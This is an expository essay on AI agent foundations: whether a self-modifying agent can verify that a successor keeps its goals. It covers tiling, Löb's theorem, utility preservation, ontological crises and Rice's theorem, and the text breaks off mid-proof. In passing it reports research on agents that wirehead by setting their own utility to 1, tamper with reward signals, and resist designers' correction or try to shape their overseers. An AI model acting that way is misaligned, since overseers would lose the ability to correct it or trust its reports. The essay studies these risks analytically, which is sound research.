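# Whether a self-modifying agent can verify that a change to itself preserves what its decisions depend on

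## The question and the ideas it rests on

A self-modifying agent is a computer program that pursues a goal and can also change its own code or write another program to take over its work. The idea is about as old as artificial intelligence. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) traces it to the Dartmouth Proposal of 1955 and cites I. J. Good's remark ten years later that such a machine might set off a feedback loop of improvement.

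A *transformation* is a proposed change to the agent, and a *successor* is the agent that results from it, whether that is the old program rewritten or a separate one. The question is whether an agent can verify, before it carries out a transformation, that the successor will keep what the agent's own decisions depend on: roughly its goals, its beliefs, its way of choosing, and its rule for accepting further successors. A *check* is a procedure for verifying this that always halts and either accepts or rejects the transformation. Verification is hard because a successor worth building is usually better at something than the agent that builds it, so the agent has to approve a program whose actions it cannot foresee.

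### The chocolate problem

The forum author cousin_it reduced this to a very small problem in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, and James Payor took it up again in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). Someone puts one of two questions to a program X:

1. Would you like some chocolate?
2. Here is the source code of another program, Y. Do you accept it as your successor?

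The chocolate stands for whatever the agent ought to go on doing. X should say yes to it, and so should every program that X accepts, every program that those programs accept, and so on without end. A program with this property is what cousin_it calls a "winner", and any other program is a "loser". So even if X always takes the chocolate, it is a loser if it accepts some Y that accepts some Z that refuses the chocolate.

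The task is to write a program that wins and also accepts a broad range of successors. Winning is easy without the second requirement. A program that takes the chocolate and rejects every successor wins, but it never improves. A program that takes the chocolate and accepts only exact copies of its own source code also wins, but it rejects a version of itself that differs only in the name of a variable.

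This problem leaves out nearly everything about real agents. There is no uncertain world, the goal amounts to a single yes, and X can read all of Y's code. These simplifications make the problem useful because they rule out vague goals and missing information as causes of failure.

### Why not predict what the successor will do?

X can nearly settle the chocolate question by running Y on that one input and reading the answer. This doesn't work for the other question, which has infinitely many inputs because any program may turn up as the candidate. Running Y on a million candidates would leave the rest untested.

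Outside the toy problem, tests are also weak because they cover only what the tester thought of. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to make an oscillator. The algorithm used the tracks of a circuit board as a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the features that seemed relevant.

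A different difficulty would remain even if the tester could think of everything, and chess is the standard illustration. The programmers of Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could not have entered a good move for every position, because there are far too many positions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that a program built that way would also have played no better than the people who filled in the moves. To get a stronger player, the programmers had to give up foreseeing its moves, but they kept a justified confidence that those moves would tend to steer the game towards a win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the odd result that as the program gets stronger, an observer becomes surer of the outcome and less sure of the next move.

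Soares and Fallenstein apply the same reasoning to an agent and its successor. If the parent could work out what the successor would do in every scenario, the successor would be no smarter than the parent.

A reader commenting on the Arbital entry objects that one could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its whole computation by hand, on paper. This is right, and it shows that the principle is about resources, since a slow agent with unlimited time can reproduce a fast one. But working through the computation by hand is just running the program slowly, for one position. An agent that did all of its successor's computation in advance, for every situation, would have no use left for the successor.

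The remaining option is to trust the successor on more abstract grounds. Justified trust in a successor whose particular actions one cannot predict is called *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces a passage in which Vinge recalls an editor telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write a certain story about an intelligence greater than our own. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the more everyday example of a driver who plans the route before visiting a new city but leaves the individual steps to a later self who will be there.

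Arbital's *Vingean reflection* states the constraint precisely. The agent may mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every" and "there is". X may reason that *every* program that Y accepts will take the chocolate, but it may not base its approval on a list of those programs.

### Behaviour and structure

Deep Blue's programmers were confident in the program because they knew how it worked. It searched the tree of possible continuations and chose moves by where they led. Knowing this is different from having a record of its moves.

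A *behavioural property* depends only on what a program outputs for each input. Taking the chocolate is a behavioural property. Being a winner is another, because two programs that answer every question alike must both win or both lose, even if their code differs. A *structural property* concerns how a program is built, and one can read it from the code or from the steps that produced the code. "Has the same source code as X" and "the part that handles the chocolate question is a single instruction to return yes" are both structural properties.

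People ultimately care about an agent's behaviour, but its structure matters because one structural fact can determine behaviour on infinitely many inputs. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect the safety of general AI systems to depend on verifying what a system is trying to do, because engineers cannot verify safe behaviour in every context. They admit that this sounds bad, and compare it to an engineer who has no idea how his airplane will fly, or whether it will flap its wings, but assures everyone that the design is very safe. But they find it hard to see what other guarantee could exist for a system that has to solve unforeseen problems.

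*Beyond Vingean Reflection* (2025), a post on a personal project site, proposes an extreme version of the idea. An agent should authorise a change to itself only after verifying that a certain core structure survives, without forecasting its successor's behaviour at all. If it cannot verify this, it should stop modifying itself. This is more a proposal than a result, and the post leaves open whether such a cautious rule might limit how capable the agent can become, and whether an adversarial successor could appear to have the right structure without having it.

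Those worries correspond to the two ways a check can err. Fix some property $P$ that successors ought to have. A check is *sound* for $P$ if it never accepts a transformation whose result lacks $P$, and *complete* for $P$ if it never rejects one whose result has $P$:

$$\text{sound: } \text{accepts}(Y) \Rightarrow P(Y) \qquad\qquad \text{complete: } P(Y) \Rightarrow \text{accepts}(Y)$$

A check can be useless even if it is sound or complete, since one that rejects everything is sound for any property and one that accepts everything is complete for any property. The exact-copy rule from the chocolate problem is sound for winning but far from complete.

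If a check can't be both sound and complete, the agent should normally give up completeness. Bostrom and Yudkowsky require soundness when they define a trustworthy assurance as a procedure that will not classify an AI as safe unless it is. Soundness matters even more along a chain of successors. An agent that wrongly rejects a change loses one improvement and can go on to consider another. If it wrongly accepts one, the program that makes the next decision about successors may have no sensible check at all.

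### The property has to include the acceptance rule

A check is sound only for a particular property, so much depends on the *specification*, the formal statement of the property to be proved. The natural first specification, "Y takes the chocolate", is too weak because it doesn't restrict which programs Y accepts. Suppose X takes the chocolate and accepts exactly those programs that take it too. X's check is sound and complete for this specification, but X still loses. For example, X accepts a program Y that takes the chocolate and accepts every program. Y then accepts a program that refuses the chocolate, so the chain breaks at the second handover.

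Checking any fixed number of handovers ahead only delays the failure. Let $Z_0$ be a program that refuses the chocolate, let $Z_1$ take it and accept only $Z_0$ as its successor, let $Z_2$ take it and accept only $Z_1$, and so on. If X examines a candidate and every program within $k$ handovers of it, X will accept $Z_{k+1}$, because $Z_{k+1}$ through $Z_1$ all take the chocolate. The next handover is to $Z_0$, which refuses it.

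What works is a property $G$ that meets two conditions:

- Every program that has $G$ takes the chocolate.
- If a program that has $G$ accepts Y, then Y has $G$.

The rest follows by induction. Take any chain $X_0, X_1, \dots, X_n$ in which each program accepts the next, and suppose $X_0$ has $G$. If $X_i$ has $G$, then by the second condition so does $X_{i+1}$, because $X_i$ accepted it. So every program in the chain has $G$ and, by the first condition, takes the chocolate. This holds for any $n$, so $X_0$ is a winner.

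A property that holds at the start and survives every permitted step is an *invariant*. The second condition makes $G$ an invariant by constraining how programs with $G$ choose their successors. "Takes the chocolate" fails this condition because a program can take the chocolate and still have a bad acceptance rule.

It is tempting to write $G$ down directly: a program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. Payor notes that this definition refers to itself before it is finished. One can see the damage in the program that accepts only copies of itself. For that program the definition reads "X is good if and only if X takes the chocolate and X is good", which comes out true whether one calls X good or not. Payor's remedy is to speak of chains:

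$$\text{good}(X) \iff \text{in every finite chain of acceptances starting at } X, \text{ every program takes the chocolate}$$

This is a precise version of cousin_it's "winner". It meets both conditions, and the induction above shows that any other $G$ meeting them implies it, so it is the weakest such invariant.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that properties agents maintain over time in this way "tile". The word comes from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which describes agents that approve the construction of agents very like themselves, making a repeating pattern. To describe the same relation, the computer scientist Nada Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, uses "policy" for the local test that each modification must pass and "guarantee" for the global property that emerges from many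 successive modifications. Amin also distinguishes systems with a fixed gate from systems that can modify the gate itself. The chocolate problem belongs with the latter, because every Y comes with its own acceptance rule.

### Proof, and why checking one is the easy part

X must now establish that Y is a winner, a claim about unboundedly many chains, without running those chains. Formal proof can establish such claims. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work began, presents a paper in which Fallenstein and Soares argue that proof was the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. They concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

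A *formal system* consists of a precisely defined language, a stock of axioms, and rules of inference that permit one to write down new sentences on the strength of earlier ones. A typical rule allows "B" once "A" and "if A then B" are on the page. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Here, in outline, is a proof about a program Y that accepts only copies of itself:

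1. Y takes the chocolate.
2. Y accepts no program except Y.
3. If a program takes the chocolate and accepts no program except itself, then every program in every chain starting from it takes the chocolate.
4. Therefore Y is a winner.

A full proof would break each line into many small steps. It would prove the first two lines by going through Y's code and the third by induction. The proof would still be finite, even though it covers arbitrarily long chains.

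The usual system in this literature is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms concern the whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs, such as "Y is a winner", because one can encode any source code as a number and any run of a program as a series of arithmetical steps. Proofs, like source code, are finite strings of symbols, so arithmetic also has a sentence meaning "there is a proof of P", which Demski and Garrabrant write as $\Box P$ and read as "P is provable".

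$P$ and $\Box P$ are different claims. If $P$ is "Y is a winner", then $P$ is about what certain programs answer, while $\Box P$ is about whether there is a list of sentences that proves $P$. Anyone who acts on a proof of $P$ infers $P$ from $\Box P$, which is safe if the formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences.

Checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one. If each line names the earlier lines it uses, a checker can mechanically compare each line with the axioms or the inference rule, so a proof of fifty lines takes about fifty comparisons. Someone searching for that proof, with only ten possible continuations at each line, faces $10^{50}$ lists of fifty lines. A clever search will skip nearly all of them, but a search for a proof that does not exist runs forever unless somebody sets a limit. Checking can also take a long time, because some short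 statements have only enormous proofs.

This gap allows a division of labour in which an untrusted party (a person, a search procedure or a language model) produces the evidence and a small trusted checker validates it. Amin traces this arrangement to LCF, a theorem-proving program of the early 1970s. The arrangement is encouraging for a self-modifying agent, since the agent could verify a claim about a successor that it could not have designed, or even proved anything about, by itself.

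In the chocolate problem, X does not have to search for proofs, because cousin_it gives it an oracle that reports whether PA proves a given sentence. A real agent would instead ask whoever proposes Y to send the proof along. Either way, the obvious program takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when $\Box(Y \text{ is a winner})$. If PA is sound, every program it accepts is a winner, so it is a winner too, and it accepts far more than copies. However, it rejects its own source code, because PA cannot prove that this program wins. This obstacle comes from Löb's theorem, which says that a sufficiently strong formal system that proves "if P is provable, then P" already proves P.

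## What must stay the same for an agent's decisions to stay the same

The chocolate problem contains a single decision, so "takes the chocolate" could describe the agent's whole goal. For an agent that faces many decisions, we need a fuller description of what determines them. The standard description comes from expected utility theory, which divides an agent into parts that a check could compare one by one.

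### The parts of an expected-utility agent

An agent of this kind has:

- a set of available actions;
- a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and which the agent updates as evidence comes in;
- a *utility function* $u$, which assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers;
- a *decision rule*, by which the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

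If action $a$ leads to outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected utility is

$$EU(a) = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i).$$

An agent's decision rule is separate from its utilities and probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes rival theories that replace or extend one of these components, for instance to allow for risk aversion. So a successor could keep the old agent's utilities and probabilities and still choose differently, because it combines them in another way.

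Two utility functions can assign different numbers to the same outcomes and still express the same preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. Someone likes Amsterdam least and Cardiff most, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets utility 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must get 3/4. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok must get 4. The second set of utilities is $4u+1$, where $u$ is the first.

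Now offer the agent a choice between Bangkok for certain and a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff:

| Utility function | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Expected utility of the coin toss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | Bangkok |
| $4u+1$ | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | Bangkok |
| Uneven change | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | Coin toss |

The uneven change reverses the decision even though it keeps the three cities in the same order. The change to $4u+1$ cannot reverse any decision. Replacing $u$ by $au+b$, with $a$ positive, turns every expected utility $EU$ into $a\,EU+b$, because the probabilities add up to 1, so the best action remains the best. Conversely, two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike always differ by such a rescaling. A check can therefore ignore the raw numbers and compare ratios of differences. Here the ratio of (Bangkok − Amsterdam) to (Cardiff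 − Amsterdam) is 3/4 in the first two rows and 1/4 in the third.

The converse depends on the words "all lotteries". If an agent only ever chooses between outcomes that are sure to happen, its decisions depend only on the order of its utilities, so the uneven change would not affect them. But few agents can count on never facing risk.

### Why identical behaviour is too much to ask

The strictest requirement, that the successor choose exactly as the old agent does in every situation, would rule out improvement. Suppose the old agent can choose Amsterdam for certain, the coin toss or Bangkok for certain, but has time to evaluate only the first two, and takes the coin toss. A faster successor with the same utilities, probabilities and decision rule evaluates all three and takes Bangkok, which is better by the old agent's own standards. A successor with more evidence will also choose differently,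 even if it started from the same prior.

A self-modification has to preserve the agent's *decision-relevant structure*, meaning the parts of the agent, and the relations between them, that determine what it aims at and how it chooses. In an expected-utility agent, the parts are its utility function (up to a positive rescaling), its prior and way of updating, its decision rule, and its rule for accepting successors. The relations matter because, for example, the utility function has to assign numbers to the same outcomes that the agent assigns probabilities to. The agent's available actions, its evidence and the quality of its search may all change.

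The way an agent updates its beliefs must also stay the same, though this is easy to overlook. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) includes among a self-modifying learner's components its family of hypotheses, its update rule and a layer that governs which edits it accepts. Drawing on work by Wang and colleagues, it argues that an edit can raise performance now and erode the conditions for learning later. After such an edit, the agent would have the same goal and, for the moment, the same beliefs, but it could no longer correct those beliefs.

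Watching an agent act will not in general reveal this structure. *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes that one may be able to assign a specific world model and utility function even to a policy that picks its actions at random. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that any policy maximises a utility function that is 1 when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Requiring a successor to maximise a utility function therefore excludes no program unless the requirement specifies which function.

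### Would an agent want to change its goal?

That paper is mainly about whether an agent that can rewrite itself would want to. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will protect its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions also pursue it. Everitt and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem and found that the argument fails for two natural designs.

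In their model time runs in steps. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a *percept*, which is whatever information the environment returns. The agent's *policy* maps the whole history of actions and percepts to the next action, so ordinary learning from experience does not count as self-modification. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the steps with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that later steps count for less:

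$$u(\text{step }1) + \gamma\, u(\text{step }2) + \gamma^2 u(\text{step }3) + \dots \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The model lets the agent modify itself by making every action a pair. One part acts on the world, and the other installs the agent's policy for the next step. In a second version of the model, the other part installs a utility function instead. The agent can install any policy that has a name, such as the text of a program, at any time. Real agents have fewer opportunities to modify themselves, so a guarantee for this agent covers them too.

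The model also assumes *modification independence*. The agent's beliefs and utilities must depend only on the parts of a history that don't record what the agent installed in itself. The utility function therefore cannot penalise rewriting as such. A blanket penalty would be an easy way to stop dangerous rewrites, but it would also stop useful ones, such as a change that lets the agent reach the same decisions faster. The assumption also restricts the model to environments that don't respond to the agent's code, which excludes worlds where other agents read the program and react to it.

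Everything then depends on how the agent values a future in which it has changed. Let $u_t$ and $\pi$ be the current utility function and policy, and let $u_{t+1}$ and $\pi_{t+1}$ be the ones that an action installs. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing that action:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\big] \\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi}\big] \\
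Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\big]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $V$ is the value of the rest of the future, calculated by the same method. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but predicts the future as if its current policy would keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent uses its current utility function and predicts that the newly installed policy will choose them.

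Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that sets its own utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose good play earns 0.6 a step on average, while an agent with nothing left to gain plays carelessly and earns 0.1. Suppose also that $\gamma = 0.9$, so no future can be worth more than 10.

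| Agent | Utility that scores the future | Policy expected to act | Value of playing on | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | New | Either | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Current | New | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, and Everitt and colleagues prove that this is always optimal for it, since no policy can achieve more than the maximum utility. The ignorant agent is indifferent to typing the command, so it may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that its future self would play chess badly after the change, so it doesn't type the command.

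Their theorem on realistic agents generalises the last row. If the first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by the realistic value function, then at every later step, whatever percepts have arrived, the policy $\pi_t$ then in force picks an action exactly as good as the one $\pi_1$ would have picked:

$$Q_1^{\text{realistic}}(\pi_t\text{'s action}) = Q_1^{\text{realistic}}(\pi_1\text{'s action}),$$

where the subscript 1 means that the *original* utility function does the scoring. The proof is an induction of the same kind as the one for the property $G$. Suppose $\pi_t$ acts optimally by the original utility function, and consider a candidate $\pi_{t+1}$ that would act worse than $\pi_1$ after some percept. That percept has a positive probability, so installing the candidate has a lower expected value than installing $\pi_1$. An optimal $\pi_t$ will not install it, and so $\pi_{t+1}$ is optimal as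 well.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already argued that agents would not choose to modify their utility functions. According to Everitt and colleagues, his result shows only that *some* optimal policy does not modify itself, which is also true of ignorant agents. In their theorem, *every* optimal policy is harmless, however it breaks ties.

The theorem covers only the histories that the agent actually produces, so a later policy may contain terrible instructions for situations that arise only after an action the agent never intends to take. If the agent took such an action by mistake, it could then follow those instructions. The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins, since this changes the percepts but not the utility function.

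The theorem also applies when the designers chose the wrong utility function, so a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) extends this concern to the people who set and enforce the goal, since such an agent has reason to shape them like any other part of its environment. A designer may therefore prefer to preserve something other than a fixed goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) studies goals that give an agent no incentive to block updates to them. It calls such a goal *recursively corrigible* if the goal gives the agent reason to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible. Like $G$, this property places one condition on the agent and another on its successors.

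### Agents that are only nearly optimal

The theorem assumes perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the model and relax this assumption. They distinguish four kinds of bounded rationality:

- An *ε-optimiser* chooses actions whose expected value falls short of the best by at most $\varepsilon$.
- An *ε-misaligned* agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function is off by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step.
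- An *ε-ignorant* agent optimises perfectly, but its probabilities for the next percept are off by up to $\varepsilon$.
- An *impatient* agent optimises perfectly but discounts the future more steeply than it should.

For an ε-optimiser that can modify itself, the expected value lost from step $t$ onwards can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

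and there are agents that come within a factor $\gamma$ of this bound. The reason is simple. When the first policy chooses its successor, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts only as $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$, so the policy can accept any future loss whose discounted value stays below $\varepsilon$.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound starts at 0.1 out of a possible 10 and doubles about every six and a half steps. It passes 1 at step 23 and reaches the full 10 at step 45. In Tětek and colleagues' worst case, an agent has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and each policy installs the next one in a fixed list. The first 44 policies take the action worth 1, and the rest take the other. The agent therefore gets nothing from step 45 onwards, but the plan looks nearly perfect from the first step because that loss has a present value of just under 0.1.

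The bound is also an average over percepts, so a successor may fail completely after a sufficiently rare percept, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

Errors of knowledge do not accumulate in this way. A misaligned agent loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.2 if $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and this limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. Wrong beliefs and wrong discounting also cause losses that do not grow with time. A perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong utility function will reject any successor that does worse by that function, so each successor it accepts has the same small error.

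Being optimal for $u$ is an invariant in the sense used in the chocolate problem, but being within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for $u$ is not, so errors in choosing successors are more dangerous than errors in the goal or beliefs that the agent passes on.

How worrying this is depends on why the agent discounts. If it really cares less about later steps, it has lost no more than the $\varepsilon$ it was willing to lose. Tětek and colleagues think it more likely that designers add a discount factor for convenience, for example because long-term optimisation takes too much computation, and in that case the decline is a real loss. They prove worst-case results, with nobody outside to correct the agent, and do not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate so fast. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ recovers Everitt and colleagues' theorem, although Tětek and colleagues say it holds only with probability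 one. The difference concerns percepts of probability zero, and both papers assume there are none.

### When the successor describes the world in new terms

Even an exact copy of an agent's utility function can become useless if the improved agent replaces its whole model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent with a classical model of physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its utility function no longer refers to anything.

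One solution is to define utility over percepts, which stay the same under any theory. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about changes in the world, and percepts are only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. De Blanc instead proposes translating the old utility function into the new model. Hibbard suggests stating the goal from the start as a specification that the agent matches to structures in whatever model it learns.

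He works with models that have finitely many hidden states. In each model, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another under action $x$, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. He looks for a map $\phi$ from each state of the new model $O_1$ to a probability distribution over the states of the old model $O_0$. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by that distribution, written $U \circ \phi$.

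To choose $\phi$, he borrows the idea of *bisimulation* from computer science, which means that each model can simulate the other. Start in a new state, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate the result back with a second map $\phi^{-1}$. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree about observations. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $D$, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, puts a number on each mismatch. The agent picks the two maps that minimise the total:

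$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns the corridor has five cells. The best map his search found in ten runs sends each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. Counting from the left, it sends the new second cell to the old second cell and the new fourth cell to the old third. It splits the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, which matches the original goal.

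This goal is easy to translate because it refers to a cell that the agent can recognise by sight. Suppose instead that the four old cells had utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. The map gives the five new cells utilities of roughly 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, so the steps are no longer even. One could equally well read the old goal as getting as far right as possible in even steps, which gives 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. The choice of translation can change the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent can either take the second cell for certain or accept a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the right end and a 70 per cent chance of the left. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.9 under both translations. The agent takes the second cell under the first translation, where that cell has utility 1, but gambles under the second, where it has utility 0.75. The old preferences do not determine which translation is right,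 because they applied only to a corridor of four cells.

There may also be more than one best map between the old and new models. De Blanc's search found several local optima. Better computing might fix that, but some ties are exact. Suppose a model has two states, "the safe holds a diamond" and "the safe holds a fake", which look the same to the agent and which none of its actions can change. De Blanc's criterion uses only the model's matrices, and swapping the two states leaves every matrix unchanged. Even if the new model is identical to the old one, the map that swaps diamond and fake scores as well as the map that matches each state to itself, so an agent that wanted the diamond might end up wanting the fake.

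De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is not computationally tractable for large models. More recent work asks when a translation is guaranteed to exist. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when the first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's variable, whatever the second agent uses. The answer is that the variable must meet two conditions:

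- *Mediation*: given the variable, the separate observations are independent of one another.
- *Redundancy*: each observation is enough by itself to determine the variable.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. The temperature can be measured from any chunk of the gas, and once it is known, distant chunks provide no further information about each other. The redundancy condition is necessary because the second agent might use a single observation as its hidden variable, and the first agent's variable must then be computable from that observation alone.

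This helps de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent but not the agent that wants the diamond, since no observation reveals what is in the safe. Wentworth and Lorell show that their conditions tolerate small errors, but say that a variable meeting them does not always exist. The two agents must also make the same predictions about the chosen observations. A successor usually adopts a new model because the old one predicted something wrongly, so the guarantee covers only goals that rest on observations the old model already predicted correctly.

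### Wanting to preserve a goal and being able to tell

Everitt and colleagues' theorem concerns what an agent wants. They assume that the agent knows what each modification would do to it, and they name relaxing this assumption as an important next step. In their model, a realistic agent values a rewrite by the expected utility of everything the new policy will do. The agent cannot work this out for a more capable successor by running through the successor's actions. *Corrigibility Transformation* similarly takes as given which actions create agents that are not recursively corrigible.

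In the chess example, suppose someone offers the realistic agent a new program that is supposed to raise its average reward from 0.6 to 0.65 a step. If the program still aims to win at chess, installing it is worth 6.45, against 6 for playing on. If it does not, and plays carelessly, installing it is worth 1.5. The agent stands to gain 0.45 or lose 4.5, so it should accept only if it is more than 10/11, or about 91 per cent, sure that the program still aims to win. The agent's wish to preserve its goal sets this threshold, but the agent needs some other way to find out what the code computes, and so whether the program meets the threshold.

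## What no automatic check can decide

An agent deciding whether to install a new program would like a procedure that reads the code and reports whether the program still aims to win at chess. But for nearly every question about what programs do, no procedure gives the right answer for all programs.

### Rice's theorem

According to Rice's theorem, no check is both sound and complete for any non-trivial behavioural property of programs in a general-purpose language. A property is *behavioural* if any two programs that give the same answers to the same inputs, and run forever on the same inputs, either both have it or both lack it. It is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice (1953) proved the theorem for properties of the set of outputs that a program produces, in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. The modern version, in the Stanford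 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, covers properties of the whole relation between inputs and outputs.

The proof relies on the *halting problem*. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program A and every input, whether A eventually stops on that input. Now suppose some check could decide whether any given program takes the chocolate. To find out whether A stops on input $i$, write a program T that does the following when someone offers it chocolate:

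1. Run A on $i$ and ignore the output.
2. If that run ends, say yes.

T takes the chocolate exactly when A stops on $i$, so applying the check to T would solve the halting problem. The check therefore cannot exist. The same argument works for any other property if T's second step is changed to "behave like W" on every input, where W is a program that has the property. If A never stops, T never answers anything, so this version works only for a property that a program that never answers lacks. If such a program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.

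This is why X could only *nearly* settle the chocolate question by running Y. If Y has not produced an answer after a million steps, X has no general way to tell whether it ever will.

Suppose we consider only programs that answer every question. X can then run Y on the chocolate question and wait, but it still can't decide whether Y is a winner. To see why, take any program A and let D be a program that:

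- takes the chocolate;
- accepts a candidate exactly when A stops within as many steps as the candidate's source code has characters.

D always answers, because it runs A for only a limited number of steps. If A never stops, D accepts no successors and is a winner. If A stops after 5,000 steps, D accepts every program of at least 5,000 characters, including some that refuse the chocolate, so D is a loser. Anyone who could decide whether D is a winner could therefore decide whether A stops. Rice ends his paper with a general result that restricting attention to functions that always give an answer does not make such questions decidable.

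### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a method that is always right about behaviour, for all programs, in a general-purpose language. Each of these conditions leaves room for a check that works:

- A check can decide many structural properties, such as whether a program contains a loop or has the same source code as another program.
- A check can decide behavioural properties in a sufficiently restricted language. If every program takes one of a thousand possible inputs and stops within a million steps, the check can run each program on all of its inputs.
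- A check can be sound if it may reject good programs. Type systems, which reject programs whose parts do not fit together, are familiar examples.
- Someone can prove things about a particular program. Rice himself remarks: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The proof that a program accepting only copies of itself is a winner is one such case.

A self-modifying agent can use all of these because it has to judge only the candidates that come up, not every possible program. Its worst case is when those candidates depend on the check.

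### A candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study that situation. They treat the current agent as a program $p$ and its proposed replacement as a program $q$, and they score programs by a very simple test:

$$J(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p \text{ stops on input 0 and outputs 1,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

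The program $q$ is an improvement on $p$ if $J(q) > J(p)$. A *certifier* $V$ is a check that reads both programs and returns 1 to accept $q$ or 0 to reject it. Moser and colleagues prove that no certifier accepts all improvements and nothing else.

Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so that $J(p) = 0$. Let $q$ be a program that computes $V(p,q)$, the certifier's verdict on $q$ itself, and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

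| Verdict on $q$ | Output of $q$ | Is $q$ an improvement? | The certifier's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | No | Unsound |
| Reject | 1 | Yes | Incomplete |

Kleene's *recursion theorem* shows that $q$ can exist even though it has to contain a description of itself. For any mechanical procedure $f$ that turns the text of one program into the text of another, the theorem guarantees a program $n$ that behaves exactly like $f(n)$. Here $f$ turns a text $e$ into the program "compute $V(p,e)$ and do the opposite", and $q$ is the resulting $n$.

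The proof is a recipe for building $n$:

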